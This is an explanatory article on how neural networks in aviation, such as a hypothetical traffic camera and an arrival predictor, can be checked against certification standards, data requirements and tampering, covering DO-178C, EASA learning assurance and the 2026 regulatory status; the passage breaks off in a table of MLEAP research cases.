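# Checking neural networks in aviation for unintended behaviour and tampering, on premise and in the cloud

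## Why a trained network cannot be checked like ordinary software

A neural network is a function whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts using example data. The aviation industry wants such networks for tasks that engineers find hard to write down as rules. Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues list several of these tasks in *Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, including detecting aircraft without transponders, reading runway signs, processing radio calls and finding early signs of failing parts.

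In *The FLY AI Report* (March 2020), the European Aviation Artificial Intelligence High Level Group asked for a way to check these systems. The report was published by EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental body for air traffic management in Europe. The expert group brought together airlines, airports, air navigation service providers (the organisations that run air traffic control), manufacturers, EU bodies, the military and staff associations. The 26 listed participants include people from Airbus, Thales, Honeywell and Heathrow. NATO was only an observer.

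The action plan at the end of the document calls for "processes, procedures and tools to check algorithms", especially trained ones, "on premise or in the cloud". The checks should establish that training, integration and maintenance were done properly and that the results come "without unintended side effects". The safety chapter has almost the same sentence, followed by five points that the action plan leaves out. The first covers procedures to test that neural networks "are delivering the right results and are not being tampered with". The other four are protecting learning algorithms throughout their life, measuring the risk that remains in their suggestions, testing their interfaces, and making sure that an installed system cannot affect safety or create a business risk. Both passages belong to the group's advice on approving ground systems, which probably explains why they mention the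 cloud. The same chapter also finds that the certification of aircraft electronics needs to change, for much the same reason.

Two hypothetical systems serve as examples. The first, a *traffic camera*, is a network aboard a small passenger aircraft that processes images from a forward-facing camera and warns the pilots about other aircraft, including those that don't broadcast their position. The second, an *arrival predictor*, is a network in a commercial cloud that uses flight plans, radar tracks and weather to give controllers an expected landing time for each flight.

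### How a network computes and how training sets its weights

A simplified example of the traffic camera fits on a page. In this example, ordinary image software has already found a dark spot against the sky and measured its contrast and its growth from one frame to the next, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An approaching aircraft appears larger in each frame. This spot has a contrast of 0.6 and a growth of 0.4.

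The network has two neurons. Each multiplies the two inputs, here 0.6 and 0.4, by its own weights, adds the products, and replaces a negative sum with zero. With weights 1 and 0.5, the first neuron gives 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. With weights −0.5 and 2, the second gives −0.3 + 0.8 = 0.5. Two further weights, 0.5 and 0.2, combine these results into a score: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. The system warns the pilots only when the score is above 0.5, so it mistakenly gives no warning here.

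The developers have labelled this example "aircraft", so the score should have been 1, and training adjusts the weights to bring it closer. For every weight, the training program works out how the error (here, half the squared difference between score and label) would change if that weight rose slightly. For the first output weight, this slope is (0.5 − 1) × 0.8 = −0.4. The program then moves the weight against the slope, so with a step size of 0.1 it rises from 0.50 to 0.54. For weights further back, the slope also includes the output weight along the path. The slope for the first neuron's weight on contrast is (0.5 − 1) × 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.15, so that weight rises from 1 to 1.015.

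| | Before | After one step |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1, weight on contrast | 1.000 | 1.015 |
| Neuron 1, weight on growth | 0.500 | 0.510 |
| Neuron 2, weight on contrast | −0.500 | −0.494 |
| Neuron 2, weight on growth | 2.000 | 2.004 |
| Output weight on neuron 1 | 0.500 | 0.540 |
| Output weight on neuron 2 | 0.200 | 0.225 |
| Score, approaching aircraft (0.6, 0.4) | 0.500 | 0.553 |
| Score, speck of dirt on the lens (0.9, 0.1) | 0.475 | 0.521 |

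The aircraft now correctly triggers a warning, but so does the speck of dirt on the lens in the last row, which has strong contrast and hardly grows. Before the step, the network correctly gave no warning for the speck, and the step had nothing to do with dirt. More training, with specks labelled 0, would lower the speck's score again but also slightly shift all the other answers. Real training repeats this over thousands of examples or more, and often on millions of weights.

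When training ends, the developers usually freeze the weights. The model is the network's structure together with its final weights, and running it on new input is called inference. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out that training uses powerful computers while inference runs on limited aircraft hardware, and that small discrepancies can arise between the two.

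The calculation above is plain arithmetic, so a frozen network gives the same score every time, apart from rounding differences between processors. Schweiger and colleagues likewise treat frozen networks as deterministic. Some writers attribute the difficulty of checking to randomness. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), for instance, treats the output of such systems as non-deterministic by design, which is wrong, or at least misleading, for a frozen network. An inspector can repeat any test at will, but it is hard to know what the test has shown.

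### How engineers check ordinary airborne software

The usual standard for software aboard aircraft is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA issued in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE published as ED-12C. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US regulator, the FAA, accepts it as one means of showing compliance, but not the only one. The FAA aligned its text as far as practicable with that of EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency.

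Two parts of the method matter here, and the first is traceability. Engineers break the system requirements down into software requirements, and those into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from. They record the links in both directions, so an inspector can start from a requirement and find its code and tests, or start from a line of code and find out why it is there.

The second is structural coverage. Engineers write their tests from the requirements, run them, and then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), written about the standard's previous edition, explains why. Tests drawn from requirements can show that the software does what it should, but not that it does nothing else, because code that no requirement called for may never run during those tests.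 Measuring coverage reveals such code. The software engineer George Romanski gives the same reason for the current edition in Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*. He says that code the tests never execute means either that the requirements are incomplete or that the software has behaviour beyond them. He adds the more practical reason that testing has to stop somewhere.

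The more severe a failure would be, the more thorough the measurement must be. The least strict version, statement coverage, requires only that every statement run once. Hayhurst and colleagues show its weakness with a program that divides z by x if x is greater than 1 *and* y is 0. A test with x = 2 and y = 0 runs the division, but it would also do so if the programmer had typed *or* by mistake, so the test would miss the error. The strictest version, modified condition/decision coverage, requires evidence that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For a decision with n inputs, this generally takes at least n + 1 tests, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. With 36 inputs, the minimum is 37 tests, while trying every combination at a hundred tests a second would take almost 22 years.

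That saving depends on the different things a program can do being in different pieces of its code. This is mostly true of hand-written software, since a programmer who adds a function has to write code for it.

### Why both steps lose their force

The first difficulty is tracing each requirement to the part of the network that implements it. The small traffic camera shall warn of approaching aircraft and shall not warn of dirt on the lens, but we cannot say which of its six weights implements the second requirement. The first neuron's weight on contrast contributes to both scores, and the training step changed all six weights at once. Bezzecchi and colleagues observe that people cannot interpret the weights of a real network, which limits any direct link between requirement and implementation. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* explains in DO-178C terms that there is no low-level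 design to trace from, because the training process and the weights take the place of source code, and the requirements specify neither.

Airborne software has long used data files to set its behaviour, and a reviewer can check each value in an ordinary configuration file separately. A network's weights are also data that sets behaviour, but nobody can tell whether 0.540 is the right value for the output weight above without running the whole network.

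The existing standard is still of some use. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel built a network that finds airport signs in camera images and worked through the development and verification objectives of DO-178C for the case where a failure would have only minor effects. They treated the training images as part of the requirements, sorted the test images into folders by requirement, and had colleagues review both. They concluded that the objectives could be met. At that level, though, the standard calls for neither low-level requirements nor structural coverage, and they traced requirements to test images without tracing them to the network's weights. For more critical uses, they identify those two items as problems and list possible substitutes. The European rules that EASA (2026) has since proposed for AI are not yet final.

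Coverage also fails as a check on a neural network, because a single test can achieve a perfect result. The code that runs the small network is a loop: for each neuron, multiply, add, and replace a negative sum with zero. When the input is the speck of dirt, the first neuron's sum is positive and the second's is negative, so the only decision inside the loop goes both ways in a single run. That one test exercises every statement and decision in the network's code. It also satisfies the strictest coverage measure, because the decision has only one condition. (The comparison of the score with 0.5 comes after the network and needs a second test.) Bezzecchi and colleagues say that a single test case can yield 100% coverage for real networks too.

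*DeepXplore* (2017) ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of fifteen networks, for tasks from reading handwritten digits to steering a car. Code coverage was 100% in every case, but *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons whose output rose above a set threshold for at least one input, never exceeded 34%. For three networks that classify photographs, it was between 0.3% and 1.5%. A set of tests can therefore run all of a network's code while strongly activating few of its neurons. Researchers have since proposed many measures similar to neuron coverage, but Dmitriev and colleagues caution that these must still be analysed and mapped to the levels of criticality before they could replace structural coverage.

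In ordinary software, an unrequested function is a piece of code that an engineer can find and delete. The false warning about dirt comes from the same six weights that detect the aircraft, so there is no separate, unexecuted part to find. Engineers can still trace and test the loop as they always have, because it is ordinary software, but those methods do not cover the content of the weights.

### Three separate questions

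The wording of the 2020 request runs together three things that need different evidence.

The correctness of a network's results is nearly always measured as a rate. The sign detector had to reach an average precision above 95%, so one misread sign would not have breached its requirement. The arrival predictor might have to predict arrival times to within two minutes for nine flights in ten.

Unintended behaviour is a response that the developers did not intend and that no one deliberately caused, such as a warning triggered by dirt on the camera lens. A good average score can hide it, since specks of dirt may be rare in the test images. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA uses the term more narrowly, for what a model does with inputs from outside its operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which it is meant to work. The wider meaning seems more useful here,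 because any aircraft camera will get a dirty lens in normal service.

Tampering means deliberately altering the data, training, model, software or hardware so that the results change. EUROCONTROL's report lists several ways to do this, from supplying false training data to disturbing the processor with a laser.

The same failure can fall under either of the last two questions. For example, the traffic camera might miss white gliders because the developers collected too few pictures of gliders, or because someone removed those pictures on purpose. Both causes could produce models with exactly the same weights, and then only the history of the data, not a test of the model, could tell the cases apart. The expert group's second point mentions learning "bad things" by accident and by sabotage together, which is reasonable for a wish list, but an inspector has to look for the two in different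 places.

Tampering and unintended behaviour need separate checks, because a model that nobody has changed since its approval may still handle dirt incorrectly, and an altered model may pass every test that its developers wrote.

### Who controls the machine

The question of tampering depends heavily on where the model runs, and in particular on who can get at the computer.

The airline and its maintenance staff control the equipment aboard an aircraft. They load approved software and may not modify it freely. The FAA already expects protection against corrupted or partly loaded software, a way to verify the part number after loading, and a mechanism that prevents accidental loading in flight. These measures seem mainly intended to prevent accidents rather than tampering, since someone who swaps the file can keep the same part number.

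*On premise* means that the responsible organisation runs the model on computers it controls, such as servers in an air navigation service provider's building. The organisation decides who has access and when to install updates, and it can inspect the machine. Its own people remain a risk. According to EUROCONTROL's report, they cause most security breaches, by malice or mistake.

In the cloud, the organisation rents computers that a cloud provider owns and its staff maintain and update. If the arrival predictor runs there, the air navigation service provider is responsible for the predictions but cannot physically inspect the computer that makes them. It has to rely on the cloud provider's reports, or on evidence that the cloud provider cannot forge.

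Two standard tools help in all three places. A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint computed from a file. Changing one weight in the model changes the fingerprint, and with a sound hash function nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. A digital signature is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from a file, usually from its hash. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the file is exactly the one that was signed, and whoever signed it had the secret key.

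Both tools help answer only the third question, and they cover only what happens after the file is signed. If the developers of the small traffic camera had signed their file right after the training step in the table, every later check would have correctly confirmed that it was the approved model, but the model would still have given the pilots a false warning about a speck of dirt.

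## How much evidence the rules ask for

Aviation rules require more evidence when a failure could do more harm, so safety engineers have to work out what harm to plan for before anyone collects images or writes tests. For example, a false warning about a speck of dirt may only make the pilots glance out of the window, or it may prompt a sharp turn close to the ground. For AI systems, EASA adds another scale based on how much of the work a human still does.

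### The severity of a failure

An assurance level sets how much evidence developers must produce, based on how severe a failure would be. Equipment aboard aircraft has five levels, A to E. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* pairs them with the five hazard classes used for large airliners. The last column below gives one example of how the required evidence increases with severity: the structural coverage that DO-178C requires at each level.

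| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Modified condition/decision coverage |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, serious injuries or a few deaths | Every decision goes both ways |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin, or much more work for the crew | Every statement runs |
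| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin | None |
| E | No effect on safety | None |

*Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024), a paper from the US trade body Aerospace Industries Association, describes a similar scale for ground software. The scale comes from another standard, DO-278A, and runs from assurance level 1 (AL 1), for software whose failure could be catastrophic, down to AL 6. AL 3 corresponds roughly to level C, and AL 5 to level D.

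Engineers determine the level with a functional hazard assessment. They list the system's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped, or if it went wrong without anyone noticing.

For the traffic camera, a silent failure is worse than a dark display. Pilots who see the display go dark know they must rely on their own eyes, but if the camera misses a glider while appearing to work, they may already be looking out less carefully than they would without it. They still have a duty to keep a lookout, so an assessor could reasonably treat the miss as a loss of safety margin and class it as major, which gives level C. A real assessment would also consider the airspace, the aircraft's other equipment and the crew's procedures, and might reach a different result.

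The arrival predictor looks less critical. A landing time that is wrong by a few minutes causes extra work and some needless waiting, but controllers still use radar to keep the aircraft apart. That suggests a rating of "minor", or AL 5. However, one model serves every flight, so the assessor should also consider what happens if all the predictions are wrong together. If the predictor placed thirty aircraft five minutes early in the same queue, the controllers' workload might justify "major" and AL 3.

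The grade is assigned to a function in a particular aircraft and operation, so the amount of evidence the same network needs can vary greatly from one use to another. The FAA suggests that level D may be enough on a small drone, even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control.

An assurance level sets how carefully people must work, but the designers have to work out separately how often the network may be wrong. Suppose the camera's network misses 5% of aircraft in single images, and the system warns if it finds the aircraft in any one of five images. The misses are not independent, because a white glider in front of a white cloud looks much the same in all five images. The chance of missing that glider could be close to 100%, whereas independent misses would occur in all five images only about three times in ten million (0.05⁵). Using five images can also cause more false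 warnings, because a speck of dirt has five chances to be mistaken for an aircraft.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) presents the draft standard that the two bodies are writing for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems. So far, the draft covers functions only up to level C in the air and AL 3 on the ground (or level 2 on a separate European scale, SWAL). Developers may not use it if the hazard assessment gives a higher level. The traffic camera would be at that limit. The FAA wants to start lower, with functions whose failure is minor, and move up as experience accumulates.

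### The human's part

EASA's other scale describes the relationship between the system and its user. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA gives four levels:

- **Level 0:** the AI gathers or analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision.
- **Level 1:** it helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide.
- **Level 2:** it makes decisions or takes actions automatically while a person oversees it.
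- **Level 3:** it operates with little or no human intervention at the time.

Both example systems are at Level 1, since the pilots decide whether to turn and the controllers decide the order in which aircraft land. If the manufacturer connected the camera to the autopilot, so that the aircraft turned away automatically under the pilots' supervision, the system would move to Level 2 even if its weights stayed the same. The severity of a failure would probably rise too, because a false detection could now turn the aircraft towards real traffic. A severity above "major" would take the system outside the draft industry standard.

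The assurance level mostly determines how rigorous the work must be and how much of it someone other than the developer has to check, while the AI level mostly determines which subjects the evidence covers. For example, in its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02), EASA adds objectives for human-AI teaming at Level 2, such as how the person and the system share authority.

An applicant who argues for a lower assurance level because the pilot makes the decision and can catch the system's errors should have evidence that pilots do catch them. Pilots can often recognise a false warning by looking out and seeing nothing, but when the system misses an aircraft, they have no warning to check. EASA warns that users may trust a system too much or too little, and suggests that authorities ask whether the human's planned role is realistic in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones.

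### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. The left arm goes down from the requirements for the aircraft to those for each system, and then to those for each item of software or hardware. Engineers build the items at the bottom. The right arm goes up as they test each item, then each system and then the aircraft against the requirements at the same level on the left arm.

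This works poorly for a trained network because the lowest-level requirements have no counterpart in the weights. EASA addresses this with *learning assurance*, its name for the planned evidence that a model was trained and verified properly. In the concept paper, EASA draws the process as a W, with one V for training and another for putting the trained model into its final form. For the traffic camera, the steps would be as follows.

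1. **Requirements.** The engineers state what the network must do and under which conditions, for example detecting light aircraft in daylight at two kilometres.
2. **Data management.** They collect and label images and divide them into separate sets for training, for adjusting the design and for the final test.
3. **Preparing the training.** Before training starts, they choose the network's structure, the training method and the measures of success.
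4. **Training.** They train candidate models and compare them on the second set of images.
5. **Verifying the training.** They run the chosen model on the test images, which played no part in its development, and disturb the images to see whether the answers hold. This is the middle peak of the W.
6. **Implementation.** They convert the model for the processor aboard the aircraft, which can change its answers.
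7. **Verifying the installed form.** They test the converted model on that processor.
8. **Checking the data and the training again.** Someone independent confirms that the data sets and the records of the training are still valid.
9. **Verifying the requirements.** The engineers show that the finished component meets the requirements from step 1. It then returns to the ordinary V, where they test the whole camera system and the aircraft.

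The steps need not run strictly in order. If the test in step 5 shows that the model misses gliders, the team may have to go back to the data or even to the requirements.

Developers cannot trace a network's weights to its requirements, so they instead provide records of how people chose the data and trained the model, and measurements of what the model does. The draft industry standard from SAE International and EUROCAE is similar. In it, the model and the processing of its data form one component, and existing standards still apply to everything outside it. For the small traffic camera, the ordinary software that measures contrast and growth would probably be part of that component, because the network cannot run without those measurements.

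EASA and the company Daedalean worked through the W for two camera-based systems, according to *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025). One system guides pilots during landing, and the other detects traffic, much like the camera in the example. They found no standard method for evaluating how such a system performs in operation, and they did not settle how to handle changes after certification or how to match the effort to the risk.

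A chapter on proportionality in EASA's concept paper outlines how to match effort to risk. It grades the objectives by risk and grades the information-security objectives separately. The provider of the arrival predictor would therefore follow the same W-shaped process as the makers of the camera, but would have fewer objectives to meet and need less independent checking.

### Objectives that nobody may be able to verify

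Some engineers doubt that developers can meet all of EASA's objectives. In a 2024 conference paper, de Grancey, Gerchinovitz and colleagues examined whether the learning assurance objectives are feasible. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* accepts the general process but reports their criticism that developers can verify some of the objectives only empirically, and others not at all.

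For the traffic camera, the developers can measure how often the model detects aircraft in images it has not seen before. This estimate depends on the chosen images, but more images will improve it. It is harder to show that the training images are *complete*, meaning they include every kind of sky, aircraft and lighting that matters, because there is no full list of skies to compare them with. EASA's research project on approving machine learning, MLEAP, also ran into this difficulty.

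The first half of the criticism seems less damaging, because ordinary software testing is also empirical and regulators accept it together with other evidence. The second half is more serious. An applicant given an objective that is impossible to meet can only produce documents that look like compliance, and an inspector then has no good reason to accept or reject them.

EASA's own papers do not reply directly to these criticisms, but they do present the guidance as unfinished. EASA describes the objectives in Issue 02 as usable but not definitive, and expected research and certification projects to supply the missing methods for showing compliance. In September 2026, it still presented methods for generalisation, completeness of data and robustness as central to making AI assurance practicable. This addresses the complaint about missing methods but not the claim that some objectives are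 impossible. Until that claim is settled, it would help if applicants stated for each objective whether they have proved it, estimated it from samples or relied on expert judgement.

### When a tool needs evidence of its own

All this work depends on tools, from the program that trains the network to the script that counts its errors. Tool qualification is evidence that a tool can be relied on when nobody checks its output in another way. The usual standard is DO-330, which EUROCAE publishes as ED-215. The Aerospace Industries Association says its purpose is to assure that the tool does the job as well as a person would.

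How much evidence a tool needs depends on the assurance level of the product and on what the tool could do wrong. A program that converts the camera's model for the aircraft's processor could introduce an error into the product, while a program that counts missed aircraft during testing could only fail to reveal an existing error. For level C software, the converter would need tool qualification level 3, while the counting program would need only level 5, the least demanding.

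Developers also increasingly use AI for such jobs. EASA set out its position on AI-based tools in the September 2026 paper. A tool may need no qualification if people check its output fully and independently. If an organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, it should qualify the tool to a level that fits the risk.

Whether a tool needs qualification depends largely on what counts as "fully" checking its output. Suppose the camera's developers use another network to mark the aircraft in 200,000 training images. If people check every mark, the tool may need no qualification. If they check a sample of 2,000 images, they are relying on the tool for the other 198,000. The independence of the check also matters, because a second network trained on the same labels could easily make the same mistakes about gliders.

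The training program is a harder case. Developers can check the weights it produces only by testing the finished model, which verifies the model's answers for the test images but not for other inputs. It is debatable whether that counts as full verification. This determines whether a team could use ordinary training software, whose makers did not follow aviation standards, without qualifying it.

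### Security has its own levels

Security needs its own assessment because a hazard assessment normally assumes that faults arise by accident. Someone who tampers with a model can choose when and where a fault occurs, so one that would rarely matter by chance may matter the first time it occurs.

For aircraft, the main security standards are DO-326A and DO-356A, which EUROCAE publishes as ED-202A and ED-203A. Engineers use them to identify threats to an aircraft or system and assign security assurance levels (SALs), which work much like the design assurance levels. SAL 3 is for the more severe threats. According to the Aerospace Industries Association, EASA introduced formal security rules for aircraft in 2020, including one for large aeroplanes, and accepts these standards as a way to meet those rules. The association found no equivalent for ground software such as the arrival predictor.

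Organisations have separate duties under two EU regulations known together as Part-IS. According to Akyurek's *Civil aviation cybersecurity EASA Part-IS sets new information security obligations*, these duties are binding, and each organisation must run an information security management system, a standing arrangement for finding and treating security risks. Regulation 2022/1645 covers organisations that design or produce aircraft, as well as airports, and has applied since 16 October 2025. Regulation 2023/203 covers airlines, maintenance organisations and air navigation service providers, among others, and has applied since 22 February 2026. EASA's *Executive Director Decision 2025/014/R* (2025) updated the guidance on how to comply.

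Part-IS would cover the manufacturer of the traffic camera and the air navigation service provider responsible for the arrival predictor. The provider's duties extend to its cloud supplier. Part-IS concerns how an organisation manages its risks, but it gives engineers no method for finding a poisoned image among 200,000.

In February 2024, the Aerospace Industries Association's cybersecurity subcommittee, with members from GE Aerospace, Boeing, Honeywell and Northrop Grumman, complained that the draft AI standards dealt with accidental errors but not with deliberate attacks. The association argued that existing standards might protect the software aboard the aircraft, but not the data and computers used to produce the model. It named *data poisoning*, which means altering training data to make the model misbehave, and attacks that keep the system from calling the model. It asked SAE and EUROCAE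 to include protection against attacks in the first issue of their standard. Without such guidance, it warned, applicants might be unable to show that their systems are secure, and authorities could not then approve them.

Work on information security started late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE reported that it was outside the scope of the first issue. Their working group had approved a security subgroup only the month before, and the subgroup was still writing its charter. In December 2026, EUROCAE's page for WG-114, its AI working group, listed a report on information security for AI-based systems as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. A report on concerns would be useful, but an inspector can't check an applicant's work against it as they could against a standard.

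The complaint applies less to EASA's guidance. Issue 02 includes information security for machine learning in the analysis applicants carry out. The Aerospace Industries Association acknowledged that EASA treats cybersecurity as fundamental, and noted that the FAA's draft roadmap did not specifically address it.

### What is binding in December 2026

Most of the documents on AI are still guidance or drafts. The main binding text is the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, but it affects aviation indirectly. Its Article 108 changes the EU's basic aviation regulation, 2018/1139, so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts detailed aviation rules on AI systems that serve as safety components. According to the recitals of the amending law, the Commission must do this without interfering with aviation's existing authorities and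 approval procedures. The article applies from 27 July 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 108*.

That amending law came out of the "Digital Omnibus", a plan to simplify the AI Act. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards. The final version, Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, sets fixed dates instead. The high-risk requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the uses that the Act lists, such as biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* also closes a gap in the aviation regulation, where seven more articles now include the duty to take the AI requirements into account.

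EASA has begun to turn those requirements into aviation rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 and opened it to public comment for three months. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the section of the AI Act that contains the high-risk requirements. Those requirements deal with poor accuracy and robustness, unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack, so the proposal's subject includes both verification and security. In EASA's wider framework, verification includes robustness testing, control of which version is in use, and a clear link to the safety assessment.

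The proposal initially limits how critical an AI function may be and rules out safety-related systems that go on learning in service, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. The two examples would meet the second condition because their developers freeze the weights. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and that EASA planned a second notice for 2026 to apply the specifications to each area of aviation. EASA did not include that notice in the list of recent work it gave the September conference. EASA says the whole task may affect the regulations on air traffic services and on Part-IS, among others, so the rules for the arrival predictor could still change considerably.

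EASA's concept papers are guidance. EASA published Issue 02 in March 2024. Proposed Issue 03, released on 3 June 2026, adds Level 3 and more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA took comments until 12 August and still labelled the paper "proposed" in early December.

The industry standard is also late. In August 2025, SAE and EUROCAE were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE still lists the document as a draft, now with a target date of 31 December 2026.

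| Document | Status on 5 December 2026 | Force for an applicant |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 108, with Regulation 2026/1744 | Law | Indirect: binds the Commission when it makes aviation rules |
| Part-IS (2022/1645 and 2023/203) | Law, fully applicable | Binding on organisations |
| DO-326A and DO-356A | Published standards | An accepted way to meet EASA's aircraft security rules |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | None yet |
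| Second EASA notice | Planned for 2026 | None |
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 02 | Published guidance | Only through the terms of a particular project |
| EASA Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | Draft | None yet |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft | None yet |
| FAA roadmap, Version I | Published plan | None by itself |

An applicant does not have to wait for the drafts. EASA already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for one project when the existing rules do not cover a new feature. The FAA similarly uses issue papers for individual projects. Its general regulations require equipment to perform its intended function and cause no unacceptable hazard. The FAA expects these regulations to be adequate for networks with frozen weights, but it considers the existing software guidance inadequate for them.

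The makers of the traffic camera would therefore have to agree with the authority on how serious a missed aircraft would be, what role the pilots play and what evidence would be enough, before doing most of the work. Another company with a similar camera might reach a somewhat different agreement.

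## Defining the intended behaviour and checking the data

Suppose the traffic camera warns pilots about a hot-air balloon. Balloons are aircraft and pilots want to avoid them, but the developers may have intended it to detect only aeroplanes, helicopters and gliders. Whether the warning is correct or unintended behaviour depends on what the developers wrote down beforehand, so an inspector can't tell from the model and its outputs alone.

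The developers have to state the conditions in which the network must work and what it must do in them. Nobody can judge whether the training images are adequate without this information, because 200,000 images may be ample for summer afternoons but nearly useless for winter mornings.

### Writing the ODD

EASA starts with the conditions for the whole system, which it calls the operational domain, and derives the network's ODD from them. (Carmakers use "ODD" for the conditions of the whole vehicle, which causes some confusion.) The network's ODD needs finer detail, as Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, explain, because developers use it to set requirements for the data and to check whether the data meet them. For the traffic camera, with invented numbers, it might look like this:

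| Condition | Whole system | Network, in five ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the other aircraft | Up to 3 km | Under 1 km, 1–1.5, 1.5–2, 2–2.5, 2.5–3 km |
| Light, as height of the sun | Daylight | 0–10°, 10–20°, 20–35°, 35–50°, above 50° |
| Weather, as visibility | At least 5 km | 8–10, 10–15, 15–25, 25–40, above 40 km |
| Background behind the aircraft | Any | Clear sky, broken cloud, overcast, countryside, town or water |

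The system operates in visibility down to 5 km, but the network's operational design domain (ODD) starts at 8 km. EASA allows a narrower range like this if the network performs well enough in only part of the system's domain. The rest of the system must then handle the difference, for example by switching the warnings off in haze and telling the pilots. One range can also depend on another, so the developers might set a shorter maximum distance when the sun is low.

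The background row is harder to define because it has no unit. It needs a written rule for where broken cloud ends and overcast begins, and two people who sort the same images by that rule should mostly agree. EASA also suggests conditions specific to the camera, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The table omits these to keep the arithmetic short.

### Requirements that a test can fail

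A requirement should start from what the pilots need and be specific enough that a test result could clearly breach it, unlike "detects aircraft reliably". For example, two light aircraft flying head-on at 50 metres per second each approach one another at 100 metres per second. If the pilots need 15 seconds to see the other aircraft and turn, the warning must come by the time they are 1.5 km apart. Requiring detection at 2 km gives the system five more seconds to find the aircraft in several images.

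The developers could then write that, within the ODD, the system shall warn about at least 95% of approaching aeroplanes, helicopters, gliders and balloons with at least 15 seconds left, and shall give no more than one false warning in ten flying hours. They should also say whether the 95% applies to each range in the table or only on average, because an average would allow the network to miss most gliders at sunset.

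The inspector can use this text to classify the camera's mistakes. Missing a glider at noon counts against the required 95%. A warning about a large bird counts towards the allowed false warnings, unless the developers decide that pilots want such warnings and change the requirement. Fog is outside the ODD, so if the camera misses an aircraft in fog, what matters is whether the system detected the fog, which is checked by monitoring in service.

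The data need requirements of their own. EASA expects applicants to set them for such things as accuracy, resolution, origin, format and protection against corruption. For the camera, they might include these:

- Every image has a record of its flight, date, camera and lens, and of each later change to the file.
- The recorded distance to the other aircraft is within 50 metres of the true one.
- Every possible combination of ranges has at least 20 images, from at least five flights.
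- No flight supplies images to both the training set and the final test set.

EASA also asks whether the data still apply to the period of use. This matters more for the arrival predictor, because once an airport opens a new runway, years of recorded landing times reflect routes that aircraft no longer fly.

### Accuracy of the labels

Training teaches the network to reproduce its labels, so the developers need to know how many are wrong. Suppose they check a random sample of 2,000 of the camera's 200,000 labels and find 40 errors. The error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4% to 2.7%, so the whole set probably contains between 2,900 and 5,400 wrong labels. If most of the errors concern distant gliders, the 2% understates the problem, and the developers should calculate a separate rate for each range in the ODD.

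A label often includes a box drawn around the aircraft. The usual measure of agreement between two boxes is the area they share divided by the total area they cover, which is 1 for identical boxes. If someone draws the box two pixels too far to the right, the result is 0.96 for an aircraft 100 pixels wide but only 0.67 for one 10 pixels wide. Distant aircraft therefore need more careful labelling than near ones.

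Checking by eye won't reveal a fault in the sensor that produced the labels. Suppose the developers take each aircraft's distance from its transponder signal, and the recorder uses positions that are two seconds old. At a closing speed of 100 metres per second, an aircraft labelled "2 km" is really 1.8 km away. The test labels have the same error, so the model appears to detect aircraft 200 metres further away than it does. A worse fault is that gliders without transponders get no label. They then count as empty sky in training, and the network learns to ignore the aircraft that pilots most need it to detect. To find such faults, the developers need a second source that doesn't share them, such as test flights against a glider that carries its own position recorder.

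Software can also search for suspicious labels. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) is the final report of MLEAP, a research project that EASA commissioned and the European Union funded. In the project, Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis used three aviation cases to test methods for assessing data.

| Case | Data | Target |
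|---|---|---|
| Transcribing radio speech between controllers and pilots | One set of 75,836 recordings, about 101 hours | No more than 10% of words wrong |
| Finding damage in photographs of aircraft skin | Training images: 3,659 for dents, 28 for lightning strikes | 95% accuracy |
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance for drones | Tables with about 600 million entries | A small network that reproduces the tables |

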